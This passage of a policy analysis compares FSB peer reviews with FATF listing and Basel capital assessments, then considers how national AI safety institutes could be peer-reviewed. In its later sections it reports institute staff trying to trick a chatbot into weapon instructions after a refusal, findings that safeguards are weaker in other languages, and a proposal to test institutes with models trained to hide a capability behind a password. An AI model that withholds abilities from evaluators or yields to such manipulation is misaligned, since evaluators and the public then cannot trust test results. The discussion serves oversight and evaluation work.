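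The contrast between Basel III and derivatives suggests that a lack of monitoring is not the main problem. The Basel Committee closely monitors whether countries adopt its rules, yet the timetable for Basel III has stretched to nearly two decades. In derivatives, the remaining work is limited and lies in jurisdictions with a small share of global trading. Monitoring may have helped in both cases, but something else must account for most of the difference. Perhaps large banks have more to lose from higher capital requirements than from reporting their trades, and so resist the capital requirements harder.

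The verdict covers all of the FSB's monitoring, which also includes stocktakes, regular progress reports and discussions in the standards committee, and it does not single out peer reviews as a failure. It also does not compare countries that had a recent review with those that had not, which might have shown whether the reviews made any difference.

Quarles worked with four senior officials, including Himino, the standards committee's chair, and the heads of BaFin and the Saudi central bank. They had some reason to defend a system they helped to run, so their admission that implementation had stalled is more convincing. Their role in the system may also have made them less inclined to ask whether the peer reviews were worth continuing.

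### From monitoring to policymaking

Quarles chose to leave examining the causes until the stage after the interim report. The FSB changed how it described that stage over the following months.

The FSB first promised to assess its monitoring tools and processes. In a summary of the interim report, it still promised lessons on the most effective approach to monitoring and recommendations for improving it. In its March 2026 annual report, the FSB said that in the next phase it would identify the causes of the slowdown and find better ways to promote implementation.

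The second report, published in October 2026, turned to how the FSB develops policy. In its one-sentence description of the report, the FSB does not mention peer reviews or monitoring, the original subject of the exercise.

The argument for the change is reasonable. If members fail to carry out a recommendation because it was too vague, too expensive or badly suited to their legal systems, checking on them more often won't help much. The FSB would do better to find out during drafting whether each government can get the necessary law through its parliament. It could also agree on fewer recommendations and give each one a realistic deadline.

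But better drafting would not help with reforms that members accepted and then neglected. The *Key Attributes* clearly state that a country needs a credible source of temporary funding, and members have had 15 years to provide it. For such reforms, the FSB still needs to know whether progress notes, letters from the chair and published ratings have any effect.

### Why officials respond to their peers, or don't

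Peer pressure is supposed to work through reputation. Supervisors have to explain a weakness to colleagues they respect and will meet again at the next committee meeting, and they may want to avoid doing so twice, even if no journalist reads the report. Officials who spend much of their careers in international committees probably feel this pressure more strongly than a minister who attends once or twice a year.

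The strength of peer pressure seems to depend on the forum. *Fears of Peers?* (2019), by the political scientists Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen, used interviews and a survey to compare five systems in which governments review one another, in areas including trade, human rights and corruption. It found that the systems differed in how much pressure they put on governments that fell short. The FSB was not among the five, and a method that embarrasses officials in one organisation may not do so in another.

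Officials may also welcome a critical review because it helps them at home, as FINMA and many European officials had reason to. In these cases the officials already agree with their peers, and they can use the report to argue against somebody else. This can be valuable, but it does not make a reluctant supervisor change its behaviour.

The officials who feel pressure from a review often lack the power to act on it. American insurance regulation, the Swiss backstop and the European credit line all depended on legislatures, whose members do not sit in the Plenary and may not know it exists. According to the FSB, Bailey's foreword to the 2025 annual report reflects on current challenges to multilateralism. When politicians doubt the value of international agreements, their officials will find it harder to win a vote by citing an FSB recommendation.

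The pressure weakens further when many governments miss a deadline, because each can point to the others instead of explaining its own delay. A government may also have a reason to wait, since a country that applies a costly rule first could lose business to countries that have not. The FSB has found that delays have become more common, which is worrying because each delay makes later ones easier to excuse.

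If this account is right, peer pressure should work best on small changes that a supervisor can make under its existing powers. The recommendation that Spain's securities regulator plan regular on-site inspections would be a fair test, because the regulator needs staff and a plan but probably no new law, and outsiders could count the inspections. If the regulator has not started by November 2027, when Spain has to report to the standards committee, it will be difficult to attribute the delay to parliament.

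## Reviews with grades and penalties: money laundering and bank capital rules

The FSB relies mainly on officials' concern for their reputation, but two other international bodies also grade the countries they review. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, rates countries and penalizes the weakest by listing them publicly. The Basel Committee grades countries' bank capital rules but attaches no penalty to a bad grade. Comparing their records helps separate the effect of a grade from the effect of a penalty.

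### How the FATF evaluates a country

The FATF's 40 recommendations require countries, for example, to make money laundering a crime and to make banks verify their customers' identities. Under the procedures for the current round (FATF, 2024), its reviews, called mutual evaluations, cover both technical compliance and effectiveness. Assessors judge technical compliance by whether the necessary laws and institutions exist, and rate each recommendation on a four-point scale from compliant to non-compliant. They also judge whether those laws and institutions achieve their intended results, rating effectiveness from high to low on 11 outcomes, such as whether the country prosecutes money launderers.

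The effectiveness ratings respond to a criticism of earlier rounds. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) found that assessors had looked almost entirely at formal compliance, and that the FATF had never shown that compliance made it more likely to achieve its goals. But effectiveness is harder to rate than a law. In a 2023 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse said that experts do not necessarily agree on what an effective law looks like.

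A FATF team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. All must complete a training course, and the FATF considers how they performed on it when picking the team. Three other experts, none from the assessors' countries, check the draft for quality and consistency. The FSB's rules for choosing reviewers mention expertise but not a training course.

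The FATF also puts the burden on the country to prove that it follows the rules and that its system works. Assessors can request documents, although the country may redact them. If the country misses its deadlines, the assessors can finish the report with the information they have, so an authority gains little by stalling. The assessors also have the final say on which areas to examine most closely.

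Some of the evidence comes from other governments. Seven months before the visit, the FATF invites them to describe their experience of working with the assessed country, including any bad experiences. For example, a foreign prosecutor who waited two years for bank records can report the delay. The assessed country sees these comments and may reply, but it does not choose who makes them.

The FATF is also stricter than the FSB about staffing. It calculates how many experts each member must supply, and members that have not met their minimum when the round ends in June 2031 will have to pay a charge. In serious cases the FATF can suspend a member.

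FATF evaluations may be no more frequent than FSB country reviews, which are about nine and a half years apart on average. The compliance website AMLP Forum describes the current round of FATF evaluations as a six-year cycle, but the FATF aims only to keep the gap between a country's evaluations to 11 years at most.

The FATF differs from the FSB in what happens between evaluations. The FATF gives each country a list of key actions and three years to carry them out before the country risks being put on a public list. Trained experts from other countries check its progress, and the FATF tries to use people who worked on the original evaluation. FSB members report on their own progress.

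### The grey list and the black list

The FATF updates two public lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them under increased monitoring. The black list is for countries the FATF considers high-risk, and it calls on other governments to take action on them. The FATF asks governments to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to require extra checks on business with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

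The grey list matters more than the other list for most countries, even though it doesn't restrict transactions. Like the FSB's recommendations, the FATF's are not legally binding on governments. But national authorities tell banks to take the lists into account, as the US Treasury's financial crime unit did after the October 2026 update. In the UK, HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) covers extra checks on customers in high-risk countries.

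Banks have good reason to take grey-listing seriously, since regulators can fine them heavily for weak controls. A bank in New York may ask for more documents before it sends a payment to a grey-listed country, or it may stop dealing with a small bank there that brings in little revenue. The local bank then has a reason to urge its government to pass the missing laws. Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement. It costs the FATF almost nothing, but the FATF cannot control how harshly banks react.

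### Whether listing changes laws

Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) examines how quickly countries made financing terrorism a crime. According to her talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, only about 20 countries had a strong law against it in 2009, and more than 100 did six years later. The current listing process began in February 2010, so the timing suggests a connection, but other pressures could have produced the same trend.

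Morse therefore used survival analysis to compare how soon listed and unlisted countries that lacked the law passed it, accounting for factors such as administrative capacity, terrorism risk and the laws their neighbours had adopted. The *Appendix for "Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing"* gives the results for several versions of the model. In the largest sample, 137 countries, a listed country was nine to ten times as likely as an unlisted one to pass the law at any given time. In smaller samples that relied less on estimated data, the figure was as low as six times.

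A country becomes eligible for the list when it has enough failing ratings, and in the same models Morse accounted for eligibility separately from listing. Eligible countries passed the law at about the same rate as others, with ratios between 0.84 and 1.16, so failing ratings alone had no measurable effect, although these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one. In most versions, listing had a larger effect where a country's banks did more business across borders, as one would expect if banks were enforcing the list.

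Listed countries are hard to compare with unlisted ones because the FATF lists countries for having poor laws. They had more to fix, and the FATF told them precisely what to pass. Statistics cannot fully correct for these differences. Morse tried to do so by matching 12 listed countries with 12 unlisted ones that had been similarly likely to be listed, but that is a small sample. Still, a ninefold difference is large enough that listing probably did speed up legislation.

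It is less clear whether the improvement lasts. ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026) reports that in June the FATF took Algeria and Namibia off the grey list and added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq. All four had already been on the list between 2010 and 2016, according to a table in Morse's appendix. Vietnam had too, and it left in 2014 but is now back. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that the FATF put Vietnam on notice for slow reform in October 2026.

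A country can be listed a second time without having repealed its laws. The FATF has raised its standards since 2010 and now rates effectiveness, so a government that passed a good law but never used it could leave the list once and return later. Still, a second listing suggests that listing is better at getting laws passed than at getting authorities to apply them.

### What listing costs

If banks enforce the list, listed countries should receive less foreign money. Researchers have found this effect with several methods, but they disagree about its size.

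*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average when a country is grey-listed. It estimates that direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each fall by roughly 3% of GDP. The paper uses quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries. It controls for other factors that affect capital flows, such as American interest rates and a country's own growth, which were chosen from a long list of candidates using a machine-learning technique called lasso.

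In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) asked the narrower question of what a formal FATF listing adds. Banks can follow an evaluation for months before the FATF announces its decision, and may pull back early. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore tried to isolate the listing's effect, partly by comparing flows just before and just after the announcement.

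| Study | Data | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse (2019) | 39 countries, ten of them listed, 2010–2015 | Foreign banks' lending to local banks falls by 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking, capital and currency flows | Inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, the IMF paper implies a loss of about $760 million in inflows, and the later paper implies a loss of $130 million to $260 million. Part of the gap comes from the narrower question. Kida and Paetzold also found that flows partly recovered soon after the drop, so a figure for the quarters around the announcement may overstate the lasting loss.

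Morse's estimate for bank lending is less secure than her result on laws. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that findings in this field depend on the choice of sample, and her lending estimate does. If the comparison includes 47 listed countries and 88 never listed, the fall in lending shrinks to between 2% and 3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One likely reason is that banks consult many lists and buy detailed information on individual customers, so they may learn little from a country's grey-listing.

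The result on laws would still hold even if listing had only a weak effect on lending. A finance minister who believes that listing will drive away foreign banks may rush a bill through parliament even if the banks would have stayed. But the threat could stop working if governments came to doubt it.

The harm can also outlast the weakness that caused it. Lagarda and Verastegui found that leaving the list reversed only 40–70% of the fall in inflows, perhaps because banks have little reason to pay to set up a relationship again once they have closed it. In her talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one. She attributed this partly to the cost of money-laundering checks and partly to other rules. People who depend on money sent by relatives abroad can lose access to it even though they had no influence over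 their country's laws.

These costs are hard to weigh against the benefits because nobody knows how much crime the rules prevent. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. Those figures leave out any criminals the rules deter, but they are low enough to raise doubts about whether better laws reduce laundering much.

### Which countries the FATF lists

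Critics argue that the FATF mainly lists weaker states. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three listed places in the Global North at the time: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. The FATF has since removed the first two. Afronomicslaw (2024), a forum on international economic law, points out that leading providers of financial secrecy such as Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan have not been on the list, although secrecy abroad helps people move illicit money out of Africa. It also suggests that Canada deserved more scrutiny after investigators found widespread money laundering in British Columbia.

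Morse's appendix supports part of the charge. It names 57 countries that the FATF listed between 2010 and mid-2016. Only three of them (Argentina, Greece and Türkiye) belonged to the FATF, whose members write the rules and decide which countries to list.

The imbalance doesn't by itself prove bias. Rich countries have more lawyers and inspectors and often had suitable laws already, so one would expect them to get better ratings. The three listed members also show that membership doesn't guarantee protection. But the FATF has applied much the same rules to a small island economy as to a financial centre, and a rating based mainly on a country's laws is a poor measure of how much dirty money passes through it. A well-regulated centre that launders 1% of an enormous flow may do more damage than a poorly regulated one that launders 10% of a tiny flow.

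The FATF has accepted some of this criticism. In October 2024 it changed its criteria for listing countries to concentrate on its own members, rich countries and countries with larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time. These changes should make the list fairer, and will also show whether it works against countries that foreign banks cannot easily stop dealing with.

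### Grades for bank capital rules

The Basel Committee began its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in 2012 to check whether members had turned the Basel III standards into national rules. A team of experts from other members compares the national rules with the Basel standards provision by provision. Where a national rule is weaker, the team uses data from the country's banks to estimate how much the difference affects their capital. The Committee then publishes a grade for each part of the rules and one overall. The possible grades are compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant.

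RCAP teams don't judge how well supervisors enforce the rules. The RCAP is therefore narrower than a FATF evaluation, but it leaves less to dispute, because the national text either contains the Basel requirement or doesn't.

A country can improve its grade by correcting its rules before the assessment ends. Together, countries have amended hundreds of provisions while under assessment. This is better evidence of influence than most FSB reviews offer, because there are few other plausible explanations when a regulator rewrites a clause within months of learning that it falls short. However, most of the amendments were technical, and regulators could often make them without going to parliament.

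In December 2014, the Committee graded the European Union's capital rules materially non-compliant overall, which showed the limits of the method. No other jurisdiction received such a low overall grade for these rules. On the same day, the Committee rated the United States largely compliant.

Most parts of the EU's rules were in line with Basel III or close to it. The treatment of derivatives received the lowest grade. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that a derivative loses value because the other party becomes less creditworthy, but the EU had exempted contracts with many companies, pension funds and governments. The Committee also objected to how the EU let banks calculate capital for some loans, including those to governments and small businesses.

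EU legislators had chosen these exceptions to protect lending and to keep hedging cheap for companies, and they did not drop them after the grade. In 2019 they extended the relief for loans to small businesses, and in 2024 they kept the exemption for derivatives when they adopted the final part of Basel III. Foreign banks did not shun European ones, and no other government imposed a penalty.

A grade, like an FSB recommendation, seems to help most when the officials who receive it can fix the problem themselves and have no strong reason to keep the existing rule.

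### The same portfolio in different banks

The RCAP also includes exercises that test the results of banks' calculations. Under the Basel rules, the capital a bank needs depends on its risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Large banks may estimate many of the weights with their own models if their supervisor approves.

Suppose two banks in different countries have identical loans worth €100 billion, and each must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If the first bank's model gives the loans an average weight of 50%, it needs €5 billion of capital. If the second bank's model is more optimistic and gives them an average weight of 40%, it needs €4 billion. A reviewer who read only the two countries' rules on models could find them identical and miss the difference.

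The Basel Committee looked for such differences by asking 15 banks to calculate the capital they would need for the same set of hypothetical trading portfolios. It published the results in January 2013. For one diversified portfolio, the banks' answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of the spread arose because supervisors had ordered certain banks to multiply their models' results by a larger factor.

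A second exercise, published in July 2013, covered lending. The Committee asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. The 32 banks largely agreed on how to rank these borrowers by risk but not on how risky each one was. The differences could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, though the effect was within one percentage point for 22 of the banks.

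These results give a reviewer information that is not in the files on a single bank. If a supervisor has approved a model that produces a capital requirement less than half that of another bank's model for the same portfolio, somebody has to explain why. The exercise does not establish which answer is right, since all the banks might underestimate the same risk. Banks also know they are being tested. The Committee did not name the banks, so investors could not put pressure on the ones with the most optimistic models.

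The exercises nonetheless contributed to a change in the rules. In December 2017 the Committee restricted the use of banks' own models and required a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Peer reviewers of AI safety institutes could run similar exercises to compare test results.

### The FSB's own list

The FSB has also tried naming countries. In March 2010 it began examining about 60 jurisdictions, including many outside its membership, to see whether they followed international standards on cooperation and information exchange between supervisors. It wanted to identify those that refused to cooperate, and it prepared possible measures against them.

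In November 2011 the FSB named two non-cooperative jurisdictions, Libya and Venezuela, neither of which was an FSB member. Rebels had overthrown Libya's government months earlier, so its failure to engage was unsurprising. Most of the other jurisdictions the FSB assessed either followed the standards well enough or had agreed to improve.

The threat of being named may have persuaded some jurisdictions to cooperate, but a list of the two countries that were named would not show that. However, the FSB was examining only whether supervisors shared information, and the countries it named had little to lose in international finance. The initiative therefore provides little evidence about whether the FSB could put public pressure on a major financial centre.

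### Comparing the three processes

The FATF's penalty is the strongest of the three because it can affect countries' access to foreign banks, which they need. The FSB and the Basel Committee cannot apply comparable pressure. The FATF also specifies what a country must do to leave the list, which gives officials a concrete case to make to their parliament. Of the RCAP's features, the FSB could most easily copy the chance to correct a rule before the grade is final, because it requires neither a penalty nor a new treaty.

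| | FSB peer review | FATF mutual evaluation | RCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Depends on the topic; sometimes only broad recommendations | 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes | The Basel III capital rules and related standards |
| Staffing | Officials whom members lend, usually 3–5 for a country review | 5–6 trained assessors; members that supply too few experts pay a charge | Experts from other members' authorities |
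| Access | Questionnaire answers, published rules and a brief visit; no right to files on individual banks | Documents, sometimes redacted, a visit and other governments' experience; the country must prove its case | National rules and data from banks; test portfolios in separate exercises |
| Grading | Normally none, but ratings in the 2026 backstop review | Separate ratings for rules and effectiveness | Four grades, for each part and overall |
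| Publication | The report, but not necessarily the country's progress note | The report, follow-up reports and the two lists | The report and grades; banks in test exercises stay anonymous |
| Penalty | A letter, a discussion or published concerns | Grey or black list, which can lead banks to restrict business | None beyond publicity |

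## National AI safety institutes and what a peer review of them would examine

Most AI safety institutes are closer to government laboratories than to supervisors. They advise ministers and developers, but they cannot make a company hand over a system, fix a fault or delay a launch. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act.

### Powers, money and access

The United Kingdom founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By its own figures, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Part of its work is trying to defeat the safeguards developers build into their systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot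 into explaining how to make an anthrax weapon, then turning to a custom algorithm when it refused.

The British institute sees unreleased systems because companies agree to show them. It has no direct regulatory powers, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a Transformer article comparing it with its American counterpart. Developers still appear to take its findings seriously. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with three of their 2026 models, GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from the American one.

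The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary and its evaluations as unclassified. The centre has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

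The US centre for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer also counts half of a two-year government loan, so it puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million and the British budget at almost six times that.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, require access to the model's source code and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

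| Institute | Power over developers | Host and resources | Access to models | Main publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | Science ministry; £66m a year, 100+ technical staff | Voluntary agreements | Test results, research, testing tools |
| United States | None | NIST; $10m a year plus a loan, under a third of the British staff | Voluntary agreements | Guidelines; model assessments until June 2026 |
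| European Union | Can demand information, order changes and fine | European Commission; over 125 staff in 2025, many on other work | Law | Guidelines and a code of practice for developers |
| Japan | None | A government information technology agency | Voluntary cooperation | Guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems |
| Singapore | None | Nanyang Technological University | Voluntary cooperation | Joint test reports, advice on testing |
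| South Korea | None; the science ministry enforces the AI law | A state electronics research institute | Voluntary cooperation | Research on evaluation |
| Canada | None | Industry ministry; C$50m over five years | Voluntary cooperation | Research, advice on disclosure |

France's institute coordinates several existing public laboratories and agencies instead of employing a large staff of its own. Australia's started work only in 2026.

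China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several universities and research institutes launched in February 2025. It represents Chinese researchers internationally but has no power over companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China has that power, and it requires a security assessment before a company may offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment focuses heavily on content that the state prohibits.

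The AI Office is the only body in the table that supervises anyone as BaFin or FINMA does. The Korean ministry and the Chinese regulator also supervise, but neither is an AI safety institute. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little record to examine. The FSB had the same difficulty with Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority in 2013.

### Decisions that have moved away from the American centre

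A review that examined only CAISI would now miss much of how the United States judges dangerous AI. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who determines through a classified testing process which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing and gives NIST only a consulting role.

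The testing framework is secret. The administration finalized it in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

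The centre has also become less visible. In a letter published in June, Senator Budd raised reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). NIST's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, but ABC News reported in November that publication had stopped. The Commerce Department had earlier deleted its description of the May agreements, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, but the agreements themselves may well continue.

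Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence, which it seems to need. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days after the centre had apparently tested the technology, but Transformer concluded that the test results had little effect on the decision.

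Private auditors may soon take over some of the checking. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Congress could strengthen the centre instead. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorize $20 million a year. That is still less than a quarter of the British budget.

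### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

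The network's new name describes a narrower job, since its members now concentrate on measuring what AI systems can do and leave aside what governments should do about the results. This probably makes it easier for the United States to stay in the network. One of CAISI's official tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and NIST (2026) said the centre would continue to promote American interests in the network's discussions.

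In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance. As AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, it covers four matters:

- how to define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test questions or tasks;
- how to make results comparable, both in running the model and in scoring its answers;
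- how to draw out a model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation;
- how to keep records and find errors in the testing software.

The network plans further guidance, with particular attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

The institutes have not published a peer review of any of their members, and their network's published plans do not include one, although some writers have proposed an international AI body modelled on the FSB. Existing scrutiny is domestic. In August 2026, for example, a member of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department to ask why the centre had lost two leaders and why it could not publish its assessments (Khanna, 2026).

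### Joint tests

The nearest thing to a mutual check is joint testing. The network had run three exercises by mid-2025.

| Date | Who took part | What they tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, on academic knowledge, languages and faithfulness to a supplied text | Small differences in method can change the results |
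| June 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore | Two models in ten languages, on five kinds of harm such as violent crime and breaches of privacy | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English; automated scoring sometimes disagreed with human scoring |
| July 2025 | Mostly the same members, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom | Agents, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber-attacks | Results depend on settings such as the number of attempts, and testers need to read how an agent reached its answer |

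The participants designed the tests to improve their methods, not to rank one another. In the second exercise, for instance, institutes contributed speakers of different languages. If a model refused more harmful requests in French than in Kiswahili, the difference came from the model or the translation and did not show whether the French or the Kenyan testers were better. The published results therefore include no measure of variation between institutes like the one the Basel Committee produced for banks.

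The American and British institutes have worked together more closely, and NIST lists a joint evaluation they did before a model's release. In November 2024, they divided the work of evaluating Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the American institute testing programming skill on a public set of machine-learning problems and the British institute testing it on its own private tasks. This gave a fuller picture of the model, but because the tasks differed, the scores could not show whether the institutes would have agreed if they had used the same tasks.

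In 2026 the two institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot. Khanna quotes their preliminary finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Institutes that sign a joint finding have presumably checked each other's work to some extent. But they share credit for the result, so neither has much reason to tell the public that the other tested badly.

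### What reviewers could examine

The FSB decides on a review's benchmark before it chooses the reviewers, but most of the important questions about an AI safety institute have no agreed benchmark.

| Matter | Evidence that reviewers would need | Agreed standard in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Rules on appointing and dismissing the head; who can stop a report; staff's shares and former employers | None for these institutes |
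| Competence | Staff skills; results on models whose abilities the reviewers already know | None specific to AI; a general standard for testing laboratories |
| Test methods | Test plans, budgets, records and scoring | Partial: the network's guidance and NIST's AI 800-2 |
| Access to models | The agreements; dates of access; versions supplied | None across countries; EU law for the AI Office |
| Handling of results | Reports to developers, ministers, other institutes and the public, with any changes to drafts | None; a Canadian paper makes suggestions |
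| Decisions on capability triggers | A threshold fixed in advance; results; margins of error; the written reasoning | None |

Independent bodies use ISO/IEC 17025, the general laboratory standard, to accredit laboratories that test food, blood or building materials. It requires impartiality, competent staff and methods that the laboratory has shown to be suitable. Reviewers could use much of it, but the network's members have not agreed to apply it to themselves.

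#### Independence and competence

An institute needs people who understand advanced AI, and many such people have worked for the companies that make it. The Star describes the British institute as staffed by former OpenAI and Google employees. Reviewers could ask whether such staff still own shares in a former employer and whether they test its models. ESMA asked a similar question about BaFin's employees after Wirecard.

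Independence from ministers is harder to define. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Her second role means that the prime minister hears from the institute, but also that she helps decide how the government interprets findings she helped produce.

Reviewers could use a rule from the Basel Committee's core principles for bank supervision, which say that a government should remove the head of a supervisor only for reasons set out in law, and should make the reason public. The American centre would have difficulty meeting that standard. The White House removed Collin Burns four days after he took over as director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months. ABC News reports that Fall resigned, while Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out. If reviewers had to report the official reason for each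 departure, they would at least establish whether an official reason existed.

Reviewers could measure the competence of AI safety institutes more directly than the FSB can measure that of bank supervisors. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability, such as writing a certain kind of computer attack, unless the user types a password. Reviewers could give every institute the same model without the password and see which ones found the ability. The reviewers would know the right answer, unlike the Basel Committee in its exercises with banks, and the test would involve no company's secrets. But an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one a developer has overlooked, and an institute that knew about the exercise would probably try harder than usual.

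#### Test methods

Of the areas a peer review would examine, evaluation methods come closest to having an agreed standard. The network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests. But the network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators, such as private testing firms, and the guidance does not commit the institutes to follow it. It also offers less help with evaluating AI agents, which the members have yet to cover properly.

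Test results depend heavily on how much effort an institute puts into testing. The British institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a certain attack on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per test will record a success rate of about 10%. If another institute allows ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. If the capability trigger were 50%, the two institutes would reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

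Reviewers would therefore have to ask what budget the institute chose, whether it was close to what a determined attacker could spend, and what the institute tested. In a paper for the network, Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole systems, including the software and tools around a model, because people rarely use a model on its own. An institute could follow good practice on benchmarks and still miss a danger that appears only when the model can search the web or run programs.

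#### Access and the handling of results

What an institute can learn from testing a model depends on the access the developer gives it. An institute that receives a model three days before release, with all its safeguards on, can learn much less than one that has a month and a version without safeguards. The AI Office can demand access by law, while the other institutes depend on agreements whose full terms are mostly not public. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the American centre renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Reviewers would need to see the old and new terms to judge whether access had improved.

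Foreign reviewers might struggle to see an institute's test results. A developer that lets the British institute examine an unreleased model has not agreed to let Japanese or French officials see the results. The FSB faces the same restriction with files on individual banks, but national supervisors have a legal right to those files. An institute that relies on voluntary access could lose it if the company objected to sharing.

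The institutes also have no common rule on publication. Canada's institute has argued in a paper for the network that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but may withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, evade safeguards or train a model on the test questions. Reviewers could make this a workable standard by asking who decided to withhold each finding and why. An institute could then defend withholding a method for evading safeguards, but it could not easily defend a halt to all its assessments.

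#### Declaring that a trigger has been reached

The American "covered frontier model" is the closest existing thing to an official capability trigger, but it leads only to voluntary early access. EU law instead presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, though the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. A reviewer can check the amount of computation fairly easily, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Many developers set their own capability thresholds, which differ from company to company.

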